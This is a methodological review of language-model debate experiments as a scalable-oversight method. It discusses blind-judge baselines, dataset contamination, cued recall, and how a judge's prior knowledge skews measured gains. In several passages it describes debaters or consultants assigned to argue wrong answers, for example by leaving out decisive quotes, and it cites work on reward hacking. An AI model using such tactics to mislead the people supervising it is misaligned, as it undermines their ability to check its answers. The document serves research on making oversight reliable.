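# Answer leakage and evidence confounds in language-model debate benchmarks

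## How debate is tested on questions whose answers are known

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle the question alone reads the exchange and chooses an answer. Most experiments use questions from existing test sets because researchers need to know the correct answers to count the judge's mistakes. But a judge can also reach the right answer without relying on the debate, and then the count no longer measures how well debate helps the judge.

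Researchers want such a method because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman gave the example of asking a model to propose drug molecules against a new disease. A model might do this better than any human, but its answer is of little use if nobody can tell whether to trust it.

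### The debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. In their example, Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the one line of argument that two capable opponents have picked out, rather than everything that bears on Alaska and Bali.

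The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They also draw an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle the problems in the class NP by checking a single answer and the evidence for it. By watching two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is far larger and that includes perfect play in any board game of reasonable length. Because real debaters are imperfect and real judges are not algorithms, Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as something to test in each setting.

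Debate was hard to test in 2018 because few AI systems were better than people at anything one could argue about. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can pass on. In their phrase, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". They first tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of an image. Two agents saw the whole image, each committed to a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the agents chose the six pixels in a debate, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time.

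*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight. Much of the evidence for debate still relies on the 2018 substitute, with a written text in place of the image.

### Two sources of questions

The text usually comes from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write questions with four answer options each. The finished dataset has 6,737 questions about 381 texts. Of these texts, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction.

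Two groups of annotators checked each question. The first group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to answer. The second read the whole text without a time limit, answered, and then judged whether the question had one clear answer, how much of the text a reader needed, and which wrong option was the most plausible, which debate researchers call the best distractor. A question counts as hard if most of the first group got it wrong, as happened for about half the dataset. When new readers with unlimited time voted in groups of three, they agreed with the official answer on 89.1% of the hard questions. This shows that skimming is not enough for the hard questions, but the checks don't measure how well a person would do without the text.

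GPQA, the other dataset, has no texts. David Rein and others at New York University collected multiple-choice questions from people with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. According to Bowman, other specialists in the same subfield can answer these questions, but scientists from other fields do poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Bowman wanted such a dataset because a long enough debate about a QuALITY story ends up quoting the whole story, and the judge can simply read it. The stories are also on the web, so experimenters have to cut off a human judge's internet access.

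On GPQA, the judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters because it knows less science. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the questions both with nothing hidden from the judge and with an explanatory text that only the debaters received.

### One debate, step by step

Michael and colleagues introduced the hidden-text debate on QuALITY, in which the debaters can read the story and the judge cannot. Their best debaters were human, most of them from a university debating team, and their judges chose correctly 84% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters, and its protocol became the template for later work.

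The experimenters first cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor. In one debate that Khan and colleagues print in full, the question is who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters of a story. In both options she is the friend and neighbor of a boy named Eddie, and the two go on a hike. In the correct option they go prospecting, find no radioactivity and have lunch, while in the distractor Eddie spends the hike teaching Teena about isotopes.

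Two copies of the same model then each receive the story, the question and an assigned answer. Their instructions are otherwise nearly identical, and neither copy is told whether its answer is correct. Each writes private notes and then an argument of at most 150 words. In the strongest version, each debater drafts 16 arguments, and a second model that has not seen the story picks the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debaters mark their quotations, and software labels each one verified if it matches the story word for word and unverified otherwise.

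The debate has three rounds, and the debaters write at the same time within each round. In the first, Debater A quoted Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby, and a line about giving up after a morning's search. Debater B, who was defending the distractor, quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive. In the second round, when both debaters could read the openings, A replied that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. B quoted more of Eddie's physics and called the hike an educational journey. By the third round, B had retreated to the claim that Teena keeps learning from Eddie throughout the story, which no longer quite matches the distractor.

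The judge sees the question, the two options and the transcript, and is told to trust only verified quotes. In this case a human judge concluded that the hike was a search and that the talk about isotopes came at dinner, and chose A with 85% confidence. Language models also serve as judges. They tend to favor an answer because of its position, so Khan and colleagues have them judge every transcript twice, once with the debaters in each order.

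Khan and colleagues rightly present this debate as a success, though it is less clear why it succeeded. A's challenge about the timing mattered, but so did the mother's question at dinner, and a judge who had seen only the right two or three quotations, without any argument, might well have reached the same answer.

### What researchers compare debate with

Judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, means little by itself because random guessing between two options is right about half the time. Researchers therefore compare it with the accuracy of the same kind of judge under other conditions.

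A blind judge sees only the question and the two options. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues call it question answering without the article. The blind judge's score is the baseline for measuring any help from debate. It is also a check on the judge's ignorance, because a blind judge who scores well above 50% must be getting the answers from somewhere. A judge with the text reads the whole story before answering. This judge's score is the upper reference point, because a judge who sees only the parts of the story that debaters reveal is unlikely to do better.

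The consultancy condition isolates the effect of having an opponent. A single model, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer, and the judge can question it between rounds. The assigned answer is right half the time, and the judge does not know when. Michael and colleagues designed the condition as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has one adviser it cannot trust and nobody to contradict that adviser. Khan and colleagues allow a consultant 300 words per turn, twice a debater's limit, so that the judge reads the same amount in consultancy as in debate.

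In another of their transcripts, the question is why nobody in a small town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, and a line in the story about his centuries of travel would have settled the matter. The consultant, who had to argue that he was using a false name, quoted the baffled postal worker and police but left out the line about travel. The human judge asked sensible questions but still leaned toward the wrong answer, with 55% confidence. An opponent with access to the story could have quoted that line.

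Consultancy is easy to beat, though, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer in a share *c* of the sessions where it is correct and in a share *w* of those where it is wrong. Accuracy over both kinds is then

½ × [*c* + (1 − *w*)].

If the consultant is equally convincing in both roles, *c* equals *w* and accuracy is 50%, however much the consultant knows. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. In their view, strong evidence for debate would be a score well above the blind judge's, or even one that matches the score of the judge with the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak.

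### The 2024 result and the usual inference

Khan and colleagues reported the figures that made hidden-text debate look promising, with GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, as both debater and consultant.

| Condition | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the text | 92.5% | about 89% (from Pang and colleagues) |

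Debate improves accuracy over the blind judge by 28 percentage points for both language-model and human judges, but their consultancy results differ. By the arithmetic above, a score of 54% means that the language-model judges accepted correct consultants only about 8 points more often than incorrect ones. Human judges did much better with a consultant, gaining 18 of their 28 points over the blind judge without an opposing debater. The human comparison is slightly inexact because the blind figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions and the debate figure from one with 47. Khan and colleagues also found that language-model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did.

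Such numbers are usually taken to show that debate makes the truth easier to recognize, since a judge who could not answer the questions alone mostly could after reading two opposed arguments. If so, debate may also help people who one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. This inference holds only if the judge succeeds because of the transcript, and specifically by weighing one case against the other. That condition can fail in three ways.

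A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have already known it, or may have guessed it from general knowledge or because a distractor sounded wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, argue that the effect of debate can't be separated from judges' prior knowledge unless their beliefs are measured beforehand. In one of their experiments, on little-known scientific and technological developments, GPT-5.2 picked the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate and about 90% of the time afterwards, so the second figure alone would have made debate look much more effective than it was.

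The judge's training data may include the dataset, a problem researchers call contamination. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen the Project Gutenberg stories in training. They saw no harm in this for their own experiment, because GPT-4 was only a debater and was given the story anyway. Contamination matters much more when a model is the judge, because the setup depends on the judge not having read the story. The blind score of 48% in Khan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that their model judges were not just reciting remembered answers. It is weaker evidence against a subtler leak, in which a quoted passage leads the judge to recall a story that the question alone did not.

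Another possible explanation is that the quotes decided the outcome. If a debater can show the judge a genuine quote that answers the question, the judge only has to read it and doesn't need the rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gains on QuALITY come from finding such evidence rather than from checking claims better. Khan and colleagues' data point the same way, since their language-model judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. One can argue that real debates should rest on checkable evidence, and Khan and colleagues expect useful versions of debate to do so. But for the hardest questions people might ask an AI system, there may be no sentence to quote that settles the answer.

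## What judges already know about the reading-comprehension questions

Hiding the story from the judge is only useful if the judge does not already know it and cannot guess the answer from the question. Researchers usually check this by scoring a blind judge. Two groups did so on QuALITY in 2023 and early 2024, and their language-model judges scored 67% and 48%. At face value, the first judge could answer a good share of the questions unaided, while the second was only guessing. The groups used different models, but they also chose their questions differently, which probably explains much of the gap.

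The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY limited what human judges knew by showing them the story for only 90 seconds, according to the *NYU Debate Training Update* from NYU's Alignment Research Group. Khan and colleagues recommend hiding the story completely because a judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the debate. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) go further in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, stating that a judge without the source text cannot rely on background knowledge. That claim is too strong because a language model may have been trained on the story.

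### Three ways to be right without the story

A model may remember the story itself. Khan and colleagues saw the age of the Project Gutenberg stories as an advantage, because their human judges were unlikely to have read them. Age is more of a drawback for language-model judges, because free text that has been online for years is likely to be in their training data. A judge that remembers a story can answer any question about it, including new ones. It should therefore get nearly all the questions right for some stories and about half right for others. Its score should also rise when the experimenter adds the title and author, and fall on stories written after its training ended.

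A model may instead remember the dataset. Pang and colleagues published the answers to the 4,609 questions in QuALITY's training and development sets but withheld those to the 2,128 test questions. Debate researchers need the answers to score the judge, so they use the public questions. Memorizing the answers helps a model with the published wording but not with a new question about the same story. A model that has memorized them should also do better on the development set than on the test set, since the two are otherwise alike. Researchers can make this comparison because Pang and colleagues set up a leaderboard that scores submitted answers to the test questions.

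The judge may instead be guessing well. One QuALITY question asks for the greatest fear of a character named Russell, and the options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer), and living forever. Somebody who knows nothing about Russell can still doubt that he fears disappointment most. Questions also reveal parts of the plot, since a judge asked why a character lied can infer that the character lied. A judge that relies on such cues should score about as well on a newly written story, and people who have never read the stories should be able to use the cues too. The judge's score should drop when the wrong option becomes more plausible.

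Pang and colleagues tested one shortcut, choosing the option that shares the most words with the text. It was right only 26.6% of the time with four options, barely better than chance. But this shortcut requires the text, so the result has little bearing on how well a blind judge can do with common sense.

A blind score lumps all of this together. To interpret it, one has to look at which judge answered which questions.

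### Two-thirds right before any debate

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, wanted to know whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, and a version of Claude 2 chose between two options. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters and the judge together on 1,586 questions and tested them on 500 others. Reinforcement learning rewarded the debaters for moving the judge toward their assigned answer, while the judge learned from the correct answers. A separate blind judge learned from the same correct answers but never saw an argument.

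| Training step | Blind judge | Judge with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 66.0% | 74.7% |
| 50 | 67.0% | 77.7% |

With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the blind judge's 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from random guessing, and its small changes from row to row are not meaningful. Claude 2 could answer many of these questions without help, and at the start of training the two arguments and their quotes raised accuracy by only about 6 points.

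Training on 1,586 questions with their answers did not improve the blind judge. If the question writers had left a regular clue, such as making the correct option longer or more carefully worded, the judge could have learned it and used it on new questions. There was therefore probably no strong pattern of this kind left for Claude 2 to learn. Radhakrishnan found the result unsurprising, reasoning that the training had only taught the blind judge to memorize answers.

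The test also somewhat favored the blind judge. Radhakrishnan picked the 500 test questions at random, and QuALITY has about 18 questions for each text, so the training set probably included other questions about the same stories for most test questions. The blind judge could have learned a writer's habits or parts of the plot from these, and it still did no better. Pang and colleagues had limited the overlap of writers between their own training, development and test sets to keep models from benefiting from one writer's style.

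There may still have been cues. A model that has read much of the internet already has a sense of which answers sound right, and Claude 2 may have been using it fully before training began. Fifty steps is also a short run. But the result makes it unlikely that the debate judge improved from 73.1% to 77.7% by learning quirks of the dataset, because the blind judge had the same chance to learn them. The improvement more likely came from the arguments, because either the debaters wrote better ones or the judge read them better. The 67% itself could still come from remembered stories, remembered answers or good guessing.

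The 500 and the 1,586 questions add up to 2,086, the size of QuALITY's development set, so Radhakrishnan probably used the whole set. If so, about half the questions were easy, and about a quarter concerned magazine articles and other nonfiction, where general knowledge helps. However, the judge's instructions suggest that all the questions were hard, since they describe each one as a question that most hurried annotators got wrong. The judge was also told that the wrong option is the most plausible distractor. If the blind judge received the same description, it had another cue, because it knew that the obvious answer is often wrong and could lean toward the other one.

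### A stricter choice of questions

Khan and colleagues selected their questions much more carefully. They kept only questions about science fiction from Project Gutenberg, so that real-world knowledge would not help. They required that every annotator with unlimited time had chosen the correct answer and called the question clear, and that the question writer's own answer matched. These conditions remove questions whose official answer is doubtful. To select hard questions, they kept only those that fewer than half of the time-limited annotators had answered correctly. Annotators also had to say, on average, that answering took more than a sentence or two of the text, but a question could still qualify if half of them thought a sentence or two was enough.

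For the human experiments, Khan and colleagues also read the questions and dropped any that made no sense when the best distractor was the only wrong option, such as those with "all of the above". They never showed a judge two questions about the same story. These steps left 200 questions for people to judge.

Pang and colleagues showed the hurried annotators the question and the options before the text appeared, so they could form a guess first. Each question had five of these annotators, so "fewer than half" means that at most two answered correctly. If the correct answer sounds right without the text, several of the five will pick it and the question will usually fail the filter. The filter therefore removes many of the cues that a blind judge could use, in addition to excluding questions that can be answered by skimming. This may be the main reason the blind score was so much lower than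 Radhakrishnan's.

The language-model judge's blind score of 48% comes from only 47 of these filtered questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 62%.

The human judges, who scored 60% blind, had almost certainly not read the stories, so any real advantage over chance must have come from cues. It is unclear whether the advantage was real, because the 480 judgments covered only 24 questions. If everybody finds the same option plausible, twenty people's answers to a question provide little more information than one person's. The margin of error is between 4 and 20 points, depending on how often the judges agreed.

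Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts for every wrong human verdict. Mistaken intuition contributed to only 5% of the errors in debates, so prior beliefs seldom misled judges. They did not analyze the correct verdicts, which would include those from judges who had guessed well.

Khan and colleagues ran a larger comparison with language-model judges, on 400 filtered questions from QuALITY's training set. They plot the scores of judge models of different strengths and report that the baselines clearly rise with the strength of the judge. This finding is about the baselines as a group, including judges with the text. If it also holds for the blind judge, the stronger models were not just guessing, since random guessing scores 50% regardless of a model's strength.

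### How some knowledge can look like none

It is tempting to conclude from a blind score near 50% that the judge knows nothing about the questions. After a filter like this one, the conclusion does not follow. The filter keeps questions that hurried readers got wrong and pairs each correct answer with the wrong option that people found most plausible. A judge with no knowledge of the story might therefore choose the wrong option more than half the time. Suppose it does so 60% of the time, except on a fifth of the questions, where it remembers the answer. Its score is then

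0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%.

Anyone who saw this score would think that the judge was guessing, although it knew every fifth answer.

This is an inference from how the filter works, not a measured result, and the human blind score is some evidence against it. People without the story preferred the correct option 60% of the time, so they do not seem to have found the distractors more tempting. The hurried annotators may have gone wrong for a different reason, such as seeing a misleading phrase while skimming, which cannot happen to a blind judge. But a language model may not find the same options tempting as a person does. The 12-point difference between the human and model judges would fit with the distractors attracting the model more, though it could also be chance, since one experiment had 24 questions and the other had 47.

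Answers to individual questions would help settle this. A guessing judge tends to change its answer when the experimenter swaps the order of the options, while a judge that remembers some stories and finds the distractor more plausible for the rest gives the same answers both times. A judge's stated confidence is a less reliable sign. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap while remaining more than 98% confident.

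The 48% also applies only to questions selected in this way. Kenton and colleagues reused the 400 filtered questions, but paired the correct answer with a random wrong option in the tasks they built from multiple-choice datasets. Reedi and colleagues took hard questions from the shortest texts first and used whichever wrong option came next in the dataset's list. The short texts in QuALITY tend to be Slate magazine articles, so Reedi and colleagues' smallest question sets, with three to ten questions, are probably mostly about journalism on real people and events. A distractor that nobody chose for its plausibility is also easier to reject. Short texts and unselected distractors both make it more likely that a judge can answer without the text, so a study that uses either needs its own blind score.

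### Testing for memory directly

Researchers can test whether a model remembers a text without asking it any comprehension questions. In a name-completion test, they remove a character's name from a passage of the story and ask the model to fill it in. The name must not be easy to guess or to work out from the rest of the passage. If a model supplies "Teena" for a girl in an otherwise anonymous scene, it has probably seen the story. In a verbatim-continuation test, researchers give the model the beginning of a passage and measure how much of the model's continuation matches the original word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model has seen the text.

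Passing such a test is stronger evidence than failing it, because a model can forget the exact wording of a story and still know how it ends, perhaps from a plot summary. But a model that knows Teena's name may not know why she went on a hike. The tests are therefore most useful alongside a blind score. A judge that does well blind only on the stories it can complete is probably relying on memory, while one that does equally well on the others is probably using cues.

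*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) provides a related measurement on QuALITY. The study aimed to teach a model the contents of a small collection of documents, so it needed texts that ordinary training data did not already cover well. It used 265 QuALITY texts with 4,609 questions, which matches the dataset's training and development sets combined. The researchers added the title and author to each question so that it made sense without the text.

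Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 39.5% of these questions correctly without the texts, against 25% for random guessing among four options. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 19% of the answers and would have scored about 60% with two options. These estimates are rough, and the questions included easy ones and ones about nonfiction. Every question also came with a title and author, so we can't tell how much the titles helped. A higher score with titles than without them would have been a sign that the model remembered the texts.

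The rest of the experiment shows what training a model needs to answer questions about a story without seeing the text. Further training on the original texts was ineffective. Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text and write new passages about how they are related. This turned 1.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) into 455 million. Training on the new passages raised Llama's score without the texts to 56.2%, a gain 80% as large as the one from giving it the texts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, reports that accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, and that simply rephrasing the originals helped far less.

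A model the size of Llama 3 8B needs many different passages about the same people and events to learn a story well. Having the story itself in its training data is not enough. Famous novels have reviews, summaries and essays written about them, and Pang and colleagues listed this as one drawback of NarrativeQA, an earlier dataset whose sources are mostly famous. Much less has been written about science-fiction stories that few people remember, which is a reason to think that the judges of 2023 did not know most QuALITY stories in detail, though larger models may need fewer such passages than Llama 3 8B did.

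The argument is weaker for newer judges. Since 2021, researchers have published thousands of questions about these stories, along with debates that retell and quote them. A model trained later may have seen this material as well as the stories. Anyone who uses a 2026 model as a judge should measure its blind score rather than rely on an older model's 48%.

### BoolQ, where the judge probably knows the facts

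BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Kenton and colleagues used it as one of three hidden-text tasks, alongside QuALITY and a version of GPQA with explanations, but they note that the article "may be unnecessary". They think language models probably know far more about the facts in BoolQ than about the plots in QuALITY. This is plausible, since many other pages repeat the facts in a Wikipedia article, and varied repetition helped Llama remember. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) found a similar dependence on training data. A measure that can be calculated before training accounted for more than 84% of the variation in how well models answered factual questions without a text.

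Kenton and colleagues recommend BoolQ for quick first tests because its articles are short and because, in their experience, it shows many of the same overall patterns as QuALITY. But the judge probably already knows the facts in BoolQ, so if debate, consultancy and the blind judge compare in much the same way on both datasets, that pattern cannot show that the judge lacked such knowledge on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues also average their main results over the three hidden-text tasks, so the blind score for the group mixes questions that a judge could probably answer from memory with questions about stories that it probably did not know.

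## How judge knowledge changes the measured benefit of debate

A judge who already knows some of the answers will score higher after a debate, but also blind, with a consultant and with the text. Debate researchers mostly care about the differences between these scores, and prior knowledge usually makes the differences smaller. It makes them larger only when it helps the judge in one condition and not in another.

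### A simple model of a partly informed judge

The following model does not come from any of the debate studies. It is a simplification that shows which way each error goes.

Suppose every question has two options, and the judge knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and gets those right in every condition. On the remaining questions it knows nothing, so it scores ½ blind. Let its accuracy on these remaining questions be *d* after a debate, *c* after a consultancy and *e* with the text. The experimenter then observes these scores:

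- blind judge: *k* + (1 − *k*)/2
- consultancy: *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*
- debate: *k* + (1 − *k*)*d*
- judge with the text: *k* + (1 − *k*)*e*

All four rise as *k* rises. When we subtract one from another, however, the first *k* drops out, because the judge gets the known questions right in both conditions:

gain over the blind judge = (1 − *k*)(*d* − ½)

lead over consultancy = (1 − *k*)(*d* − *c*)

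Both differences shrink by the factor (1 − *k*). The gap recovered is the gain from debate divided by the gain from having the whole text. Since both gains shrink by the same factor, it cancels:

gap recovered = (*d* − ½) / (*e* − ½)

Here is an example with *d* = 0.75, *c* = 0.55 and *e* = 0.95.

| | Judge knows nothing (*k* = 0) | Judge knows 40% (*k* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 50% | 70% |
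| Consultancy | 55% | 73% |
| Debate | 75% | 85% |
| Judge with the text | 95% | 97% |
| Gain over the blind judge | 25 points | 15 points |
| Lead over consultancy | 20 points | 12 points |
| Gap recovered | 56% | 56% |

The debates are equally good in both columns, although debate accuracy is higher in the second and the gain is smaller. Judging the debates by either measure alone would therefore be misleading.

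Two experiments fit the predicted shrinkage, although neither measured *k*. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) grouped judges by their initial confidence in their answers. Among the least confident, final accuracy was 76.7% with debate and 56.4% with consultancy, a lead of 20 points. The lead was 10 points for moderately confident judges and 7 for the most confident. Confidence is an imperfect measure of knowledge, though, because a judge who is sure of a wrong answer may also ignore the debate.

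The other experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), used a judge model's verdicts to train a stronger model. One debater, Alice, gave an answer and the other, Bob, responded. In some runs, Alice then replied to Bob. The researchers expected this reply to matter more to a judge that could not solve the problems itself. The reply helped when the judge was deliberately weakened, but preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no advantage from it.

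### Comparing judges by the gap recovered

The share of the gap that debate recovers is useful for comparing judges who start with different amounts of knowledge. For example, the language-model and human judges in Khan and colleagues' study both gained 28 points from debate. With the full text, the models would have gained 44.5 points and the people about 29, so debate recovered 63% of the gap for the models and 97% for the people.

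The figure for human judges is probably too high, because the 89% accuracy for readers with the text comes from Pang and colleagues' less strictly selected questions. Khan and colleagues expect such readers to get at least 89% of the more strictly selected questions right. If they would get all of them right, debate recovered 28 of 40 points, or 70%, which is not much above the figure for language models.

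The judge's prior knowledge also makes the gap recovered noisier, though in this model it does not bias the estimate. With *k* = 0 in the example above, the whole gap is 45 points, so an error of 3 points in the debate score changes the gap recovered by about 7 percentage points. With *k* = 0.8, the whole gap is 9 points, and the same error changes the gap recovered by about 33 percentage points.

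### Estimating the effect on questions the judge did not know

If the model holds, the blind score *b* gives the share of known answers, *k* = 2*b* − 1. One can then take the known questions out of the observed debate score *D*:

*d* = (*D* − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the blind score before training was 67.2%, which implies that *k* was about 0.34. The debate score was 73.1%, which implies an accuracy of about 59% on the remaining questions. The same calculation gives 63% after 25 training steps and 66% after 50.

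Debate therefore helped more than the raw scores suggest. The observed gain over the blind judge grew from 6 to 11 points during training, while the implied gain on questions the judge did not know grew from 9 to 16. Still, 66% is a modest score for a judge that has read an argument for each answer, with verified quotes. The estimates are also imprecise, each with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, based on 500 test questions and assuming the blind and debate scores are independent.

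They also depend on doubtful assumptions. *k* combines remembered answers and cues in the options, though the two can behave differently. A judge who remembers a third of the answers and a judge who leans slightly toward the right option on every question can both score 67% blind. For the second judge there is no separate set of unknown questions, so the 59% does not measure anything real. Even for the first judge, the remaining questions may be harder to argue about than the known ones, and *d* would then understate what debate would do for a judge who knew nothing.

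The model also assumes that a judge who does not know the answer is right half the time, which fails when judges hold false beliefs. Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. In their debate condition, people chose the true statement only 41.3% of the time before the debate, which would make *k* negative. If a judge is sure of the wrong answer on a share *m* of the questions, then 2*b* − 1 equals *k* − *m*. A blind score of 67% could mean that the judge knew 34% of the answers and guessed the rest, or that it knew 44%, was sure of the wrong answer on 10%, and guessed the rest.

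In Carro and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 gained less than 6 points from debate, but its score was already about 85%, which left little room for improvement. With these cautions, the calculation implies that it knew about 70% of the answers before debate, and that its accuracy on the other 30% was about 68% after debate, or 18 points above guessing.

### When the transcript reminds the judge

The analysis so far assumes that the judge knows the same answers in every condition. This assumption fails with cued recall, when a quotation, such as the line about uranium in the debate over Teena and Eddie's hike, leads the judge to recall a story that it did not recall from the question alone.

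Let *r* be the share of the questions the judge cannot answer blind for which the transcript brings back the answer. If *k* = 0, observed debate accuracy is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

With *r* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.75, this comes to 85%. The blind judge still scores 50%, so debate appears to add 35 points, although it would add only 25 for a judge who had never seen the story. If the score with the text stays at 95%, the gap recovered also rises from 56% to 78%.

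Cued recall can also offset the reduction in measured gain caused by answers the judge already knows. Suppose the judge knows 20% of the answers unaided and recalls a quarter of the rest after reading the transcript. It scores 60% blind and 85% after debate, again a gain of 25 points. This figure is correct only because the two effects happen to cancel, which cannot be detected from the two scores alone.

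For cued recall to explain the language-model judges' whole gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment, with the debates themselves no better than chance, the transcript would have had to remind the judge of about half the answers. Less recall is more plausible. If it happened on a fifth of the questions, *d* would be 70% rather than 76%, and debate would still have helped a good deal.

The consultancy score is some evidence against widespread recall. Consultants quote the story too, and the same judges scored only 54% with them. If a few quotations were generally enough for the judges to recall the plot, they should have caught many of the consultants defending the wrong answer. This evidence is not decisive, because a consultant defending a wrong answer will avoid the most revealing passages, which an opponent in a debate will quote.

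If consultancy reminds the judge as often as debate does, cued recall reduces debate's lead over consultancy but increases its gain over the blind judge. In the example with *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.55, consultancy accuracy rises from 55% to 73%. Debate's lead falls from 20 points to 12, and its gain rises from 25 points to 35. A study would therefore understate the benefit of debate if it reported only the lead and overstate it if it reported only the gain.

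### When a consultant talks the judge out of the truth

The model also assumed that a judge never abandons an answer it knows. A persuasive consultant may change that, especially if nobody is there to object. Suppose that consultants arguing for the wrong answer talk the judge out of a share *q* of what it knew. They argue for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, so consultancy accuracy becomes

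*k*(1 − *q*/2) + (1 − *k*)*c*.

If the judge knows 40% of the answers and *q* is one half, the consultancy score drops from 73% to 63%. If debate leaves the judge's knowledge intact, the debate score stays at 85%. Debate's lead over consultancy is then 22 points, compared with 12 points when no knowledge is overridden and 20 points for a judge who knew nothing.

The lead becomes larger than it would be for an ignorant judge when *q* is greater than 2(*d* − *c*), whatever the value of *k*. In the example, this means wrong consultants have to overturn more than 40% of what the judge knew. If they overturn less than that, the lead is still too small, though not as small as the simple model implies.

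One symptom is a consultancy score below the blind score. In the example, the judge scores 70% blind and 63% after the consultancy, so it would do better to ignore the consultant. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, both language-model and human judges did better with a consultant than blind. The model judges also had little measurable knowledge for a consultant to override.

Carro and colleagues' results are less clear. People in their consultancy condition were right 51.25% of the time beforehand and 48.75% afterwards, so the consultants did about as much harm as good, but these averages don't show whether many people switched answers in both directions or very few did. People in the debate condition improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Comparing only the final scores would put debate ahead by 9 points, while comparing the changes puts it ahead by nearly 19, because the debate group started from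 a lower score.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate's lead over consultancy was smallest among confident judges. If the lead came mainly from consultants talking judges out of firm and correct beliefs, one would expect it to be largest among those judges, so the data suggest that such overriding was not the main source.

It is debatable whether this kind of inflation is an error. Real supervisors also have prior knowledge, and an opponent who stops them from being misled is useful. But hidden-text experiments are supposed to measure how much debate helps a judge with questions it could not otherwise answer, which is different from protecting what the judge already knows.

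### Can leakage explain a null result?

The model is also relevant to an argument about experiments in which debate did not work. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had little or no advantage over direct answering when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described this as one of several results that challenged expectations of debate.

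In the comments, Nasir, who was thinking of replicating the experiments with Llama, asked whether the team had checked for the test questions in the models' training data. A team member, apparently Shah, whom another commenter addressed by name, replied that the team had probably not checked in any depth, and that leakage should affect all the methods, "hopefully to similar extents".

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task and beat the blind judge on the hidden-text tasks. Nasir suggested that leakage might still bias the comparison, because a judge that had memorized the answers would do equally well with debate and consultancy. Nasir was wrong that the team had observed equal performance, but whether leakage biased the comparison remains a good question for the tasks where debate barely beat direct answering.

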